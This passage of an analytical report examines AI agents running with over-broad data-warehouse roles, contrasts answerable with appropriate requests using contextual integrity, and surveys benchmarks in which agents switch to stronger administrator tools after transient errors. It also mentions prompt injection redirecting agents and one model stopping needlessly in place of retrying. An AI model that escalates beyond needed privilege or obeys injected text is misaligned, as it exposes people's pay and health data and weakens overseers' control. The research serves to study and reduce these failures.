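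These defaults have a reasonable defence. AWS says it can't know which services a customer's code will call, so any narrow role it created in advance would be a guess. A wrong guess would break the program, often for a new customer who doesn't yet know how to fix it.

Narrow roles also need maintenance. *Snowflake RBAC and secure views in practice* points out that a role covering only today's tables will fail on the first table added later. Grants on a whole database avoid this problem. Snowflake's *Managing access with inherited grants* presents them as the standard choice when a role should have the same privilege on every current and future object of one type. If the retailer added a table of online sales, the agent could give incomplete answers until an administrator granted access to the table.

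Permissions are even harder to limit when the agent's tasks change. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub token limited to reading one repository would be enough for summarizing open issues. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. The user would then have to stop and arrange more access, perhaps several times a day.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) tested whether applications built on AWS Lambda still worked after their permissions were reduced. In a local emulation of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved as they had before. On AWS itself only 21 did, largely because one application couldn't be deployed there. The researchers traced only one failure to the reduced permissions. Their analysis had missed a call made through another company's code, so it cut the permissions too far. These results are encouraging,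 but they may not carry over to agents, because the functions had fixed code and an agent writes its queries as it goes.

The defence is therefore strongest at the start, when nobody knows what the work will need. It weakens once the retailer has several months of queries to review, and it never justified access to the 9 tables with pay or health data, which clearly have nothing to do with shoe sales.

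### How much granted access goes unused

The largest count of unused permissions comes from Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), written with Cyera. The two companies sell products for managing access and protecting data. The report covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and workers left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days.

This figure resembles the retailer's 96% only by coincidence, because Oso defines a permission as the ability to perform a kind of action. A worker who reads one document out of 1,000 has therefore fully used the permission to read documents. Workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach, a separate measure that is closer to counting tables.

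Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports from the same data that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. Together, those figures imply that less than 1% of permissions were used in these applications, so a few heavily used applications presumably account for much of the 4% used overall. Much of the unused access thus belongs to people who never open the application. For an agent that does the work of an active employee, the 83% that active employees leave unused is a better guide than the overall 96%.

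That figure probably overstates the excess, since some unused access is still needed. The retailer's YEAR_END role, for example, might go unused from April to June and be essential in January. But Oso acknowledges that its sample consists of companies that already invest in managing access and data risk, so the excess may be greater at other companies.

Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) reports that Unit 42, another security company, analysed more than 680,000 cloud identities and found that 99% of users, roles and services had excessive permissions, some unused for 60 days or more. Unlike the previous figure, this is the share of identities with any excess, and it doesn't measure how large the excess was.

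University researchers Yeboah-Duako and Datta avoided the problem of short observation periods by reading code instead of activity logs. For 789 open-source Lambda applications, they compared the permissions the code required with those the developers had granted. The developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, but the code needed only 1,896.

Most of that total comes from a few very broad grants. The 184 applications that used wildcards in their permissions account for about 98% of everything granted. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1, and just over half of the applications had no excess that the analysis could detect. Shared policies were a common cause of the remaining excess. In one application, five functions shared a policy with six permissions, although each needed only one.

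Evidence about the tools that agents use is less direct. Many agents connect to tools provided by programs called MCP servers, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications for sensitive operations. They found network operations in 1,438, system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237, file operations in 613 and direct memory operations in 25.

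These figures count what the code does, so they do not measure unused permissions. They still give a hint of the excess, because Li and colleagues also report that MCP servers typically run directly on the user's machine with little isolation and can read files, start programs and use the network. The scan found no file operations in 1,949 of the applications, about three-quarters, so any of those that run in the usual way can read the user's files without needing to.

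### Why unused access did less harm in people's hands

Excess access can last for years because it causes no errors. An analyst will ask for a missing privilege the same morning but has no reason to mention access to 20 tables they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues similarly say that excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it.

People also had to make an effort to misuse the extra access. To read the pay tables, one of the retailer's analysts would have to know or find out that they existed, write a query, and risk losing their job. Cyera describes people's slow pace and routines as a natural ceiling on what they do with their permissions.

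This limit never applied to programs that an outsider had taken over. Yeboah-Duako and Datta cite the breach at the bank Capital One, where wildcard permissions exposed more than 700 storage areas and sensitive customer data.

An agent running under the ANALYST role has the analysts' privileges without their routines or their fear of dismissal. If a table's name seems to match the question, the agent may open it even though no analyst has read it for years. Oso contrasts the 9% of records that workers opened with an agent that reads 100%, but calls this an illustration, not a finding. On most days the sales agent would have no reason to open the pay tables, but the retailer can no longer count on the effort and personal risk that kept its analysts away from them.

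## Whether a question can be answered and whether it should be

The retailer's analysts stayed out of the pay tables partly because they knew that colleagues' salaries were none of their business. An agent with the analysts' privileges can find out which questions it is able to answer by trying, but being able to answer a question doesn't mean it should.

### Two definitions

A request is answerable if some sequence of permitted tool calls yields an answer. For a request *q*, a session *s* and a set of tools *T*:

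A question *q* can be answered in *s* with the tools in *T* if and only if there are calls to those tools whose results together answer *q*, and the system permits every one of those calls in *s*.

The agent can answer a question if the data it can read gives it at least one way to work out the answer. If the sales agent can't read individual salaries but can read each department's wage bill and headcount, it can still work out average pay by department. Since an extra role never removes access, switching on YEAR_END can only add to the requests the agent can answer.

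A request is appropriate if the flow of information it causes suits its purpose, the people the information is about and the people who receive it, and switching on YEAR_END changes none of these.

The definition of appropriate draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) tied privacy to the norms of particular social settings. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. Such norms explain why people don't ask even friends at work what they earn, yet expect to report their own income to the tax authorities.

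A complete norm has five parameters. Suppose the payroll office sends an employee's salary to the HR manager in confidence. Payroll is the sender, the HR manager is the recipient, the employee is the subject, and salary is the information type. "In confidence" is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves. Other possible conditions are the subject's consent, a legal requirement or a sale. If the recipient is a curious coworker instead of the HR manager, sharing the same figure from the same table becomes inappropriate. Nissenbaum cites survey research suggesting that people can interpret a data practice differently if its description omits one of the five parameters, and questions to an agent usually omit several.

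Purpose enters the theory through the setting rather than as one of the five parameters, because norms make sense only in light of what a setting is for. Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, imagines a visitor from space who reports on a hospital's roles and routines without mentioning that it exists to treat illness. The audience at home couldn't make sense of the report. Anupam Datta, who helped to formalise the theory, urged adding "use" as a parameter because US privacy rules so often refer to it, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded". *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) cautions that purpose in the legal sense doesn't fit neatly into the theory. For an agent, it seems safest to consider purpose explicitly alongside the five parameters.

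Whether a question should be answered is harder to settle than whether it can be. The warehouse can compute whether a session permits a query, but two reasonable managers may disagree about whether store teams should see each other's average pay. Nissenbaum starts by favouring established norms, then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical values and the purposes of the setting, so a new flow of information may be better than the old custom. Agents complicate this because, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, one agent may work across many contexts at once, and the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance.

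### How permission comes to stand in for appropriateness

The access check does not take the purpose of a request as an input. Byun and Li, computer scientists who studied privacy in databases, saw this as a basic mismatch, because a privacy policy concerns which data a company uses for which purpose. The check roughly approximates two of Nissenbaum's parameters, with the table standing in for the information type and the principal for the recipient. The principal may not be the only recipient, since an analyst may paste the answer into a presentation for 30 store managers.

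Snowflake's data protection policies can now test whether an agent is active in the session. Snowflake's *IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED (SYS_CONTEXT function)* gives the example of an employee table that shows agents only the last four digits of a social security number, while a person who queries it directly sees the whole number. The policy does not take into account the reason for the query, so a payroll clerk checking records through an agent sees the same four digits as an analyst who uses one to look up coworkers out of curiosity.

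A company could also supply a purpose itself. Snowflake's *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents* explains how a program that calls an agent can attach a fixed value to the run, such as a sales region, which a policy then uses to filter rows. The retailer's program could attach the value "pay review" in the same way, and a policy could hide the pay rows from any run without it. Researchers have built similar databases that attach allowed and prohibited purposes to the data. But the policy could not verify that the program's declared purpose was true. The premise still holds for an ordinary check, which uses no declared purpose.

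The model reads the question, so it could in principle make up for what the check lacks, but people seldom say why they are asking. An analyst might ask "What is the average pay by team?" to plan next year's budget or because of a personal grievance, and the wording would be the same.

The model may not know that the data is sensitive either. In their guide to Snowflake's agents, *Best Practices for Building Cortex Agents*, Wang, Richards and colleagues write that an agent first chooses tools from their descriptions, without inspecting the full data model. They suggest that developers write down the agent's purpose, users and limits, and one of their sample instructions tells the agent not to provide customers' contact details, for privacy reasons. Such instructions help, but somebody has to think of each one. If the retailer's developer described the general SQL tool as "runs queries on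 company data", the model would have to recognise health data from the rows themselves or from the names of tables and columns, and a table name like ABS_2026_V2 would reveal little.

Developers also build agents to complete requests. In Snowflake's loop, the model receives a failed query as another result and tries to answer with what it has. Wang and colleagues, in their sample instructions, tell a sales agent to lead with the direct answer and avoid hedging. Training reinforces this tendency to the extent that developers reward models for completing tasks. But developers also train models to refuse some requests, and *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Nissenbaum's theory to this problem, using invented scenarios that specify what an assistant may share with hotel staff, for example. The premise that agents complete requests therefore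 describes a tendency, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

If neither the privilege check nor the model has access to a request's purpose, and the model tends to finish its tasks, often only a missing privilege will stop an inappropriate request. Permission then serves as the test of whether a request is appropriate. This has some basis, because a grant often records somebody's decision that the people in a role are entitled to certain information, and Nissenbaum counts entitlement among the transmission principles. The test would work well for SALES_READER, which covers 12 sales tables, but it works badly for ANALYST, which can read pay data only because of a staffing review that ended long ago.

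In the IDSA article on Snowflake, Neha Duggal states as fact that Cortex Agents check whether a query can be answered with the permissions available, but don't independently check whether it is appropriate for data of that sensitivity. Duggal works for P0 Security, an access-security vendor that stands to gain if companies worry about this. The article reports no test in which someone asked an agent inappropriate questions. Its main evidence is the attack on Cortex Code, which shows that broad access is dangerous when hostile text redirects an agent, but shows little about how an agent treats an honest question.

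Taken literally, Duggal's claim is too strong. Wang and colleagues write that the planning model may classify a question as out of scope, and that Snowflake's built-in instructions include safety guardrails. But checking scope only partly substitutes for checking appropriateness, because scope depends on what the developer wrote, and a question can be out of scope without being improper. Duggal's word "independently" is easier to defend, since Snowflake's description of the loop doesn't require the agent to establish that a query is appropriate before running it.

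Snowflake's own advice fits this narrower version of the claim. Its *Agent identity* says customers can use Snowflake's identity features to answer questions such as whether access was appropriate for the task. These features include records of agents' queries, which people can review afterwards. For protection beforehand, *Securing the Agentic Enterprise Starts with the Data* (2026), also from Snowflake, applies least privilege to the data first.

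### When the caller's role can't use a tool

Suppose the retailer's agent has one tool for sales and another for staffing costs, and a store manager's role can use only the sales tool. Until September 2026, the manager would have received an error even when asking about shoe sales, because Snowflake rejected the whole run as soon as it found a tool the role couldn't use. Since then, Snowflake has continued the run with the sales tool and attached a warning about the other one.

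The change grants no new access. The manager still can't read staffing costs, and the privileges required to do so are the same. The only difference is how a missing privilege affects the rest of the run.

According to Snowflake's *Inaccessible tool handling*, the agent tries to match the question to the tools that the caller's role can use. If it is confident that these tools are enough, it answers without considering whether the caller should have the answer. If it isn't confident, it typically explains that it needs access to more tools.

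Developers can choose a stricter setting for each agent. With "reject", a run starts only if the role can use every named tool that Snowflake checks in advance, and the error lists all the tools that failed. "Legacy" keeps the old behaviour of stopping at the first failure. Every setting tests only access, so an analyst whose roles cover sales and staffing costs passes whatever the question.

The advance check also doesn't cover stored procedures or the general SQL tool, so a run can start even if the caller lacks the privileges they need. For Cortex Analyst, Snowflake checks access to the semantic view but not to the tables it describes. In these cases, the missing privilege becomes apparent only when a call fails partway through the run, and the agent continues after the failure.

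An incomplete set of tools can also produce a misleading answer. Suppose the store manager asks why the shoe department's profit fell in March, and the cause was overtime pay. If the agent can see sales and returns but not staffing costs, it might blame a small rise in returns. Snowflake's chat product displays the warning beside the answer, but a company's own app has to be programmed to show it. If the developer has told the agent to use all available MCP servers, Snowflake omits the inaccessible ones without warning, so the manager may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

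### Four requests to the sales agent

The requests in the table below illustrate the difference between the two notions. Unless stated otherwise, the agent has its general SQL tool and runs with caller's rights.

| Request | Answerable? | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst asks for sales by region | Yes | Yes |
| An analyst asks for average pay by team | Yes | Depends on the purpose, the readers and the size of the teams |
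| An analyst asks why one store's shoe sales fell, and the agent joins the sales data to a health table | Yes | The question is, but the join almost certainly isn't |
| An HR manager asks for an employee's salary | Yes, if the manager's role can read pay data; no, if the agent runs under SALES_AGENT | Probably, if the manager needs it for HR work and nobody else sees it |

Regional sales totals don't describe any individual, so contextual integrity doesn't apply to them. The retailer may have commercial reasons to keep the figures inside the company, but an analyst who works there is an obvious recipient. Most questions to a sales agent are probably like this, which helps explain why companies can run one for months without noticing the difference between what it is permitted to answer and what it should answer.

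Average pay by team can reveal a person's salary without naming anyone. If a team has two members and an average salary of $41,000, a member who earns $38,000 can calculate that the other earns 2 × 41,000 − 38,000 = $44,000. A minimum group size would prevent this. Snowflake's *Aggregation policies* describes a rule under which a table returns only aggregates over groups of at least a chosen size. With a minimum of 5, Snowflake would merge the smaller teams into a remainder group with no team name, or return empty values if that group was still too small.

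If the pay table has one row per employee per month, a team of one has 12 rows after a year and passes a minimum of 5. The retailer would have to set the policy to count employees instead of rows. Even then, someone could ask for the average pay of a team of six, say $40,000, and then for the average without one named member, say $39,000. Both groups are large enough to pass, and that member's salary must be 6 × $40,000 − 5 × $39,000 = $45,000. Snowflake warns that a determined person can get around the rule with enough queries, and recommends it for partners the company already trusts. An agent that writes its own SQL could run both queries for a single request. The policy makes some inappropriate answers harder to get, but it treats someone planning a budget the same as someone prying into a colleague's pay.

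The shoe question is proper. But suppose the agent looks for explanations in every table it can read, joins March sales to the health table, and reports that two of the store's shoe specialists were on medical leave. The analyst never asked for health data, and the specialists disclosed theirs only to arrange their leave. *Beyond Disclosure* distinguishes legitimate access to information from legitimate transfer of that information from one context to another. ANALYST's privileges determine only whether the access was legitimate.

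Nissenbaum describes an earlier version of this problem from the 1980s, when US officials began matching databases. By comparing lists of welfare recipients and federal employees, the government could find people who were on its payroll while claiming benefits. The match produced a fact that neither list contained, and the practice alarmed Congress, which passed a law on computer matching in 1988. In those matches officials chose which databases to compare, whereas the sales agent makes that choice during the run, and the analyst may learn of it only from the answer.

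The agent could have looked at stock levels or prices instead. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent can choose among plans that need different resources and disclose different amounts, so limiting it to the permissions needed for execution doesn't determine which plan it should follow. Leaving out the word "medical" might not protect the specialists' privacy. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes three common ways agents violate privacy: they give more detail than the task needs, share information too widely, or leave out the sensitive fact but disclose enough for the recipient to deduce it. If the agent reported only that two specialists had been "unavailable throughout March", colleagues at the store could probably guess that the reason was medical.

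If the agent runs under SALES_AGENT, it can't answer the HR manager's request, even though the manager is entitled to see the salary and could get it from the payroll system. If it runs with caller's rights, it can answer, and the main concern becomes who else will see the result. Developers who monitor a Snowflake agent can examine traces of its planning, tool use and answers, so the people who maintain the sales agent might see a salary meant only for HR. The retailer could reasonably direct pay questions to a separate agent even when the person asking is entitled to the answer.

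### Whether a model's judgement could replace the limit

Models can weigh context and do decline requests. This is a serious objection to relying on permissions, because a list of grants doesn't contain the deciding facts in any of the four cases. A model that knows the analyst's job, the reason for the question and the likely readers could allow average pay for a budget and refuse it for gossip. It could also drop the health table and try stock levels instead. Giving the role access to the pay and health tables allows these queries whatever their purpose, while removing that access also blocks the budget planner.

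Researchers are working on models that do this deliberately. *PrivacyFlow* requires an agent to label each planned flow of information with details such as its recipient and information type, simulate what the recipient could do with the information, check the flow against the norms of the context and reach a verdict before acting. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) found that current language models in simulated conversations shared information with its rightful recipients but also disclosed it to people who weren't entitled to it.

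A model's judgement could replace a permission limit only if it were reliable on the rare bad request as well as on average. If the sales agent receives 1,000 inappropriate requests for pay data in a year and declines 99% of them, it still answers 10. If its role can't read pay data and none of its tools offers another route to it, the agent can't answer any of them, however they are phrased. The model would also have to avoid refusing the budget planner too often, or analysts would start working around it.

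An agent that reliably judges honest users' requests could still be misled by prompt injection, which is text written to corrupt its judgement. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) points out that user requests, documents and tool results all enter one planning channel with equal influence. A customer review that persuades the agent to look up salaries might also persuade it that the lookup is appropriate, but the review's wording has no effect on the warehouse's list of grants.

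The model would also need accurate information about purpose and recipients, but it has little way to check an analyst's claim to be preparing a budget. It would have to decide early too, ideally before the query runs. Once the salaries are in the model's working text, refusing to repeat them keeps them off the analyst's screen but not necessarily out of the traces or the agent's later steps. Deciding early is difficult because, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes, nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will access.

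Some researchers who want agents to consider purpose therefore also keep a fixed check. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* has a model propose short-lived permissions for a task, and a conventional program must validate them before any action takes effect. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), the purpose of a request can only narrow the set of tools an administrator has already authorized, so a persuasive but false purpose could at worst give the agent that full set. The paper also acknowledges that approving a tool call doesn't prove that every later use of the returned data will fit the purpose.

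## Experiments on whether agents limit their own access

If models reliably left excess privileges unused, over-scoped roles would matter much less. Several research groups tested whether they do in 2026. Some gave models a choice between more and less powerful tools and recorded which ones they used. Others tested whether models withhold information they can reach but shouldn't share.

### Weaker and stronger tools

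Suppose the retailer's sales agent had a narrow tool for querying the 12 sales tables as well as its general SQL tool. Either could find March's best-selling shoes, but the general tool can also reach pay and health data. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) call it over-privileged tool selection when an agent picks the stronger tool before ruling out the weaker one.

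Their definition applies to each step of a task. Write *p*(*t*) for the privilege level of tool *t*, and *U*ᵢ(*x*) for the tools that could each complete task *x* alone and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step *i*. Then:

The choice of tool *t* at step *i* is over-privileged if and only if some tool *t*′ in *U*ᵢ(*x*) has *p*(*t*′) < *p*(*t*).

The definition is relative to the tools available. Using the general SQL tool would not count as over-privileged if no other tool could answer the question.

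To measure this behaviour, Yang and colleagues built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, education and healthcare. Each scenario has one task and six simulated tools, three weaker and three stronger. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so a model never needs a stronger one. Two language models, followed by human reviewers, checked this for each scenario. An automatic filter also removed scenarios whose wording made the weaker tools look inferior.

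The first call to each weaker tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools work on the first call. An agent has five turns, and on each it can retry a tool, switch to another or stop. A scenario counts against the agent if it uses any stronger tool while a weaker one remains untried.

In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, called an ordinary enrolment tool and received an error message with a request to retry. It then switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules, although it had two other ordinary tools left to try.

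Across eleven models, the rate of over-privileged selection ranged from 2.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Six models exceeded 30%, and three stayed below 10%. Size explains only part of the variation, since Qwen3.5-397B has about fifty times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and still reached 33.3%.

The scenarios cover five kinds of excess. The closest to the retailer's problem is exposing more data than the task needs, with rates from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B. Most models were more likely to use an administrator's authority or skip a safety check than to affect people or systems beyond those the task required.

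Agents mostly used stronger tools after a weaker one had failed. Of the 53 scenarios in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool, it did so immediately in 5, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by running the same scenarios without the failures. Qwen3-8B then used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% when the failures were included.

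Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors lower a model's confidence in the weaker tools, but they leave the mechanism to later research. Temporary errors are common in real company systems, so a test without them would have made many of these models look more restrained than they are.

### Training models to refuse harmful requests

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests. Yang and colleagues tested whether such training also makes models cautious about powerful tools. They applied AgentAlign, a training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks, to two small models, then measured harmful behaviour on a separate test and selection of over-privileged tools on ToolPrivBench.

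| Model | Harm score before | Harm score after | Over-privileged selection before | Over-privileged selection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4 | 10.5 | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 | 6.7 | 50.4% | 60.7% |

The training worked for its intended purpose, but it barely helped one model choose weaker tools and made the other worse at it. This makes sense because the tasks, such as enrolling a student, are harmless, so a model that has learned to spot harmful requests wouldn't refuse them. The result covers only two small models and one training method, so some other safety training may have contributed to the low rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

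### Telling the agent which tools are powerful

A model can't prefer the least powerful tool unless it can tell which one that is. In ToolPrivBench, models have to work this out from ordinary descriptions. Parkinson and colleagues tested whether explicit labels would help and ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions.

The baseline prompt contained no guidance about privilege. The second condition added an instruction to use the minimum permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same privilege level first. The third attached a label to each tool, such as "[Privilege: administer, cost 9/10]", and the fourth combined the labels with the instruction. The fifth was a control in which the labels gave a typical response time instead, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

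In the table, premature escalation means using a stronger tool while a weaker one remains untried, as in ToolPrivBench. The last two columns give the share of scenarios the agent completed without using a stronger tool.

| Model | Premature escalation, baseline | With instruction | With labels | With both | Completed with weaker tools only, baseline | Same, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
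| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 29.8% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 21.3% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 9.9% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
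| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Privilege labels alone cut premature escalation by about a quarter on the two smaller Qwen models, and by half or more on Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2. The instruction reduced it more than the labels did on all three Qwen models, and by about as much on DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2. The irrelevant labels did not reduce premature escalation on any of the eight models, so the reduction came from the content of the privilege labels. On DeepSeek, the irrelevant labels raised it from 18.6% to 30.7%, apparently because the model ended fewer runs without calling any tool.

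Llama improved partly because many of its runs ended before it could escalate. After its first error, it often called a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run. With labels, this happened in 296 of the 544 scenarios, and the share of scenarios it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%.

The labels were also more accurate than a company could expect its own to be. Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted the numeric labels from the tools' names and descriptions, and they perfectly separated the weaker tools from the stronger ones in every scenario. In a smaller trial on two Qwen models, replacing 30% of the labels with random numbers left most of the benefit intact. That is reassuring about honest mistakes, but a model can still follow a wrong label, so someone who could edit a tool's description could make a dangerous tool look weaker than it is.

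### Escalation avoided and escalation delayed

ToolPrivBench does not count using a stronger tool as a failure once the agent has tried all three weaker tools. An agent passes if it calls each weaker tool once, gets three temporary errors and then uses a stronger tool. The stronger tool is still unnecessary in this case, because a second call to any of the weaker tools would succeed.

Parkinson and colleagues therefore separated delayed escalation, where the agent uses a stronger tool only after trying every weaker one, from avoided escalation, where it completes the task without a stronger tool. Three runs in which Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article show the difference. In the baseline run, it called one weaker tool, got an error and went straight to a stronger tool. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each, and then used the same stronger tool. With labels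 and the instruction, it called the first weaker tool, got the error, called it again and succeeded.

Under ToolPrivBench's measure, only the baseline run is a failure. But the second run would leave the publisher no better off, because in both runs the agent ended up using authority it didn't need.

Labels delayed much of the premature escalation they appeared to prevent. On Qwen3.5-397B, labels alone reduced premature escalation by 19.3 percentage points, while delayed escalation rose by 15.1 points. The share of scenarios it completed using only weaker tools rose by less than 3 points. DeepSeek and the two smaller Qwen models followed the same pattern, but Kimi's share rose from 5.5% to 14.2%.

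The instruction was better at preventing escalation altogether, probably because it tells the agent to retry at the same level. Combined with labels, it raised Qwen3.5-397B's share of safe completions from 18.8% to 51.1%, but that model still used a stronger tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction worked at least as well without the labels. GPT-5.2 then completed 68.9% of scenarios safely, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 30.0%.

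### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed so little

Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated prematurely in 1.5% of baseline scenarios but completed only 19.9% of them. In most scenarios it called each weaker tool once, received three temporary errors, and stopped to report the problem. It often added that it had deliberately not used the stronger tools.

Parkinson and colleagues count a scenario as completed only if some tool call succeeds, so an honest report of a failure scores the same as a run that ends in confusion. Stopping was safe in terms of privilege but unnecessary, since a single retry would have finished the job.

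How much this matters depends on who reads the report. An analyst at the retailer could ask again a minute later, but a sales summary due before the shops open would be missing. The instruction raised Claude's completion rate to 32.0%, and nearly all the added completions used only weaker tools. Claude's low escalation rate therefore reflects both real restraint and a reluctance to retry that would frustrate many users.

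### Training models to prefer weaker tools

Because prompts helped less after repeated failures, Yang and colleagues tried changing the models themselves. They first trained three small Qwen models on 1,994 example runs in which an agent compares the tools' privileges and keeps to the weaker ones. They then used reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt a model makes at a task.

A run scored 1 if the model completed the task with weaker tools only, and −1 if it used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones. Using a stronger tool after trying every weaker one scored 0.3, and other failures scored 0.1. A small adjustment discouraged long answers. Both stages were necessary for at least one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose scores collapsed towards zero when it was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

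Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged selection fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Of the two 4-billion-parameter models, the version that reasons before answering ended at 18.9% and the other at 39.7%. The models lost little general ability. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 81.6 to 81.3, and its score on a test of tool selection was unchanged. Qwen3-4B lost the most, keeping 95.8% of its tool-selection score.

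These are large improvements, but the training closely resembled the test. In both, a weaker tool fails on the first call and works on the second, so a model could do well by learning to retry, without weighing privileges. The scoring also gave partial credit for delayed escalation, which ToolPrivBench doesn't count as a failure, so some of the improvement may come from models delaying escalation rather than avoiding it.

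Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a model in a more realistic setting, where it runs real commands inside isolated environments. They rate each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. For a whole run *τ*, the vector *z*(*τ*) holds the highest rating reached on each dimension. Each task *x* has a vector *n*(*x*) of the ratings that suffice to complete it, and the excess is:

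Excess(*τ*, *x*) = max(*z*(*τ*) − *n*(*x*), 0), calculated separately for each dimension.

This measures excess in what the agent does, rather than in what an over-scoped role would let it do. For example, if the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the agent only needs to read the file, and changing any file is excess.

After training on 1,500 tasks, Qwen3.5-4B completed 98.5% of test runs safely, up from 64.4%. Runs in which it succeeded but used more authority than it needed fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. It safely completed all 1,020 runs on types of task absent from its training, up from 689. However, Tu and Tu wrote the training and test tasks themselves, and the headline figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the other two reached about 86%, compared with 97.6% for the best and 61.7% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu present the training as an addition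 to permission checks and isolation, not a replacement.

### How much depends on the test

A model's score can change greatly with the design of the test. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on skills, written guides that tell an agent how to do one kind of task and what it may do along the way. In the first part, a model chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the second, it received a skill and chose from more than 50 tools for each of 1,543 requests. The tests involved email, online shopping and computer files.

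In the first part, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed on 35.5% of requests and the worst failed on 52.7%. In the second part, failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%. In most failures, the model chose something broader than necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate on ToolPrivBench, exceeded the necessary privileges in 56.0% of the tool choices.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The second part counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even a harmless extra. But the first part counts only skills with a higher privilege level as excessive, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed on 40.3% of requests. Convenience may be a more important difference. The broader options in FORTIS often require fewer details, such as a folder name or an item number, so they are easier to use even when nothing has failed. The retailer's general SQL tool is similarly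 convenient, because one query can replace several calls to narrower tools.

ToolPrivBench isolates a model's preference by making every tool sufficient for the task, but real tools are rarely interchangeable. An agent may need two or three together, or may have good reason to doubt that the weaker one can do the job. The benchmark's scripted errors also exclude messages such as "permission denied", so the tests give no evidence about whether an agent would look for another way to the same data after the warehouse denies it access.

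All the tools in ToolPrivBench and FORTIS are simulated, and none of the models in these tool-choice experiments is among the strongest of December 2026. Newer models may well score close to zero on ToolPrivBench, as some older ones already did, but the FORTIS results are a reason not to assume they would show the same restraint elsewhere.

### When a role forbids the data

An agent can choose the narrowest tool available and still give the result to the wrong person. For example, the HR manager's agent might look up a salary through a payroll tool made for that purpose, then post it in a channel that store staff read. Tool-choice tests can't detect this mistake, so evidence about disclosure has to come from other experiments.

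The simplest experiments give the model an explicit rule. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) defined the task as answering a user's question only if the data permitted to the user's role is enough, and refusing otherwise. Fei, Jiang and colleagues ran such a test in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), using 53 databases and 21,502 question-role pairs. The prompt listed the columns the role could use and the operations it could perform on them, and the model had to either write a query within those limits or refuse.

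In one example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales per employee. The analyst's role grants access to the sales table but not to employees' departments. The obvious query joins the sales table to the department data, which exceeds the role's permissions.

The table shows how often three of the models broke the rules, as a share of all requests, on databases adapted from three existing tests. The last row gives the share of requests in each full set that a model should have refused.

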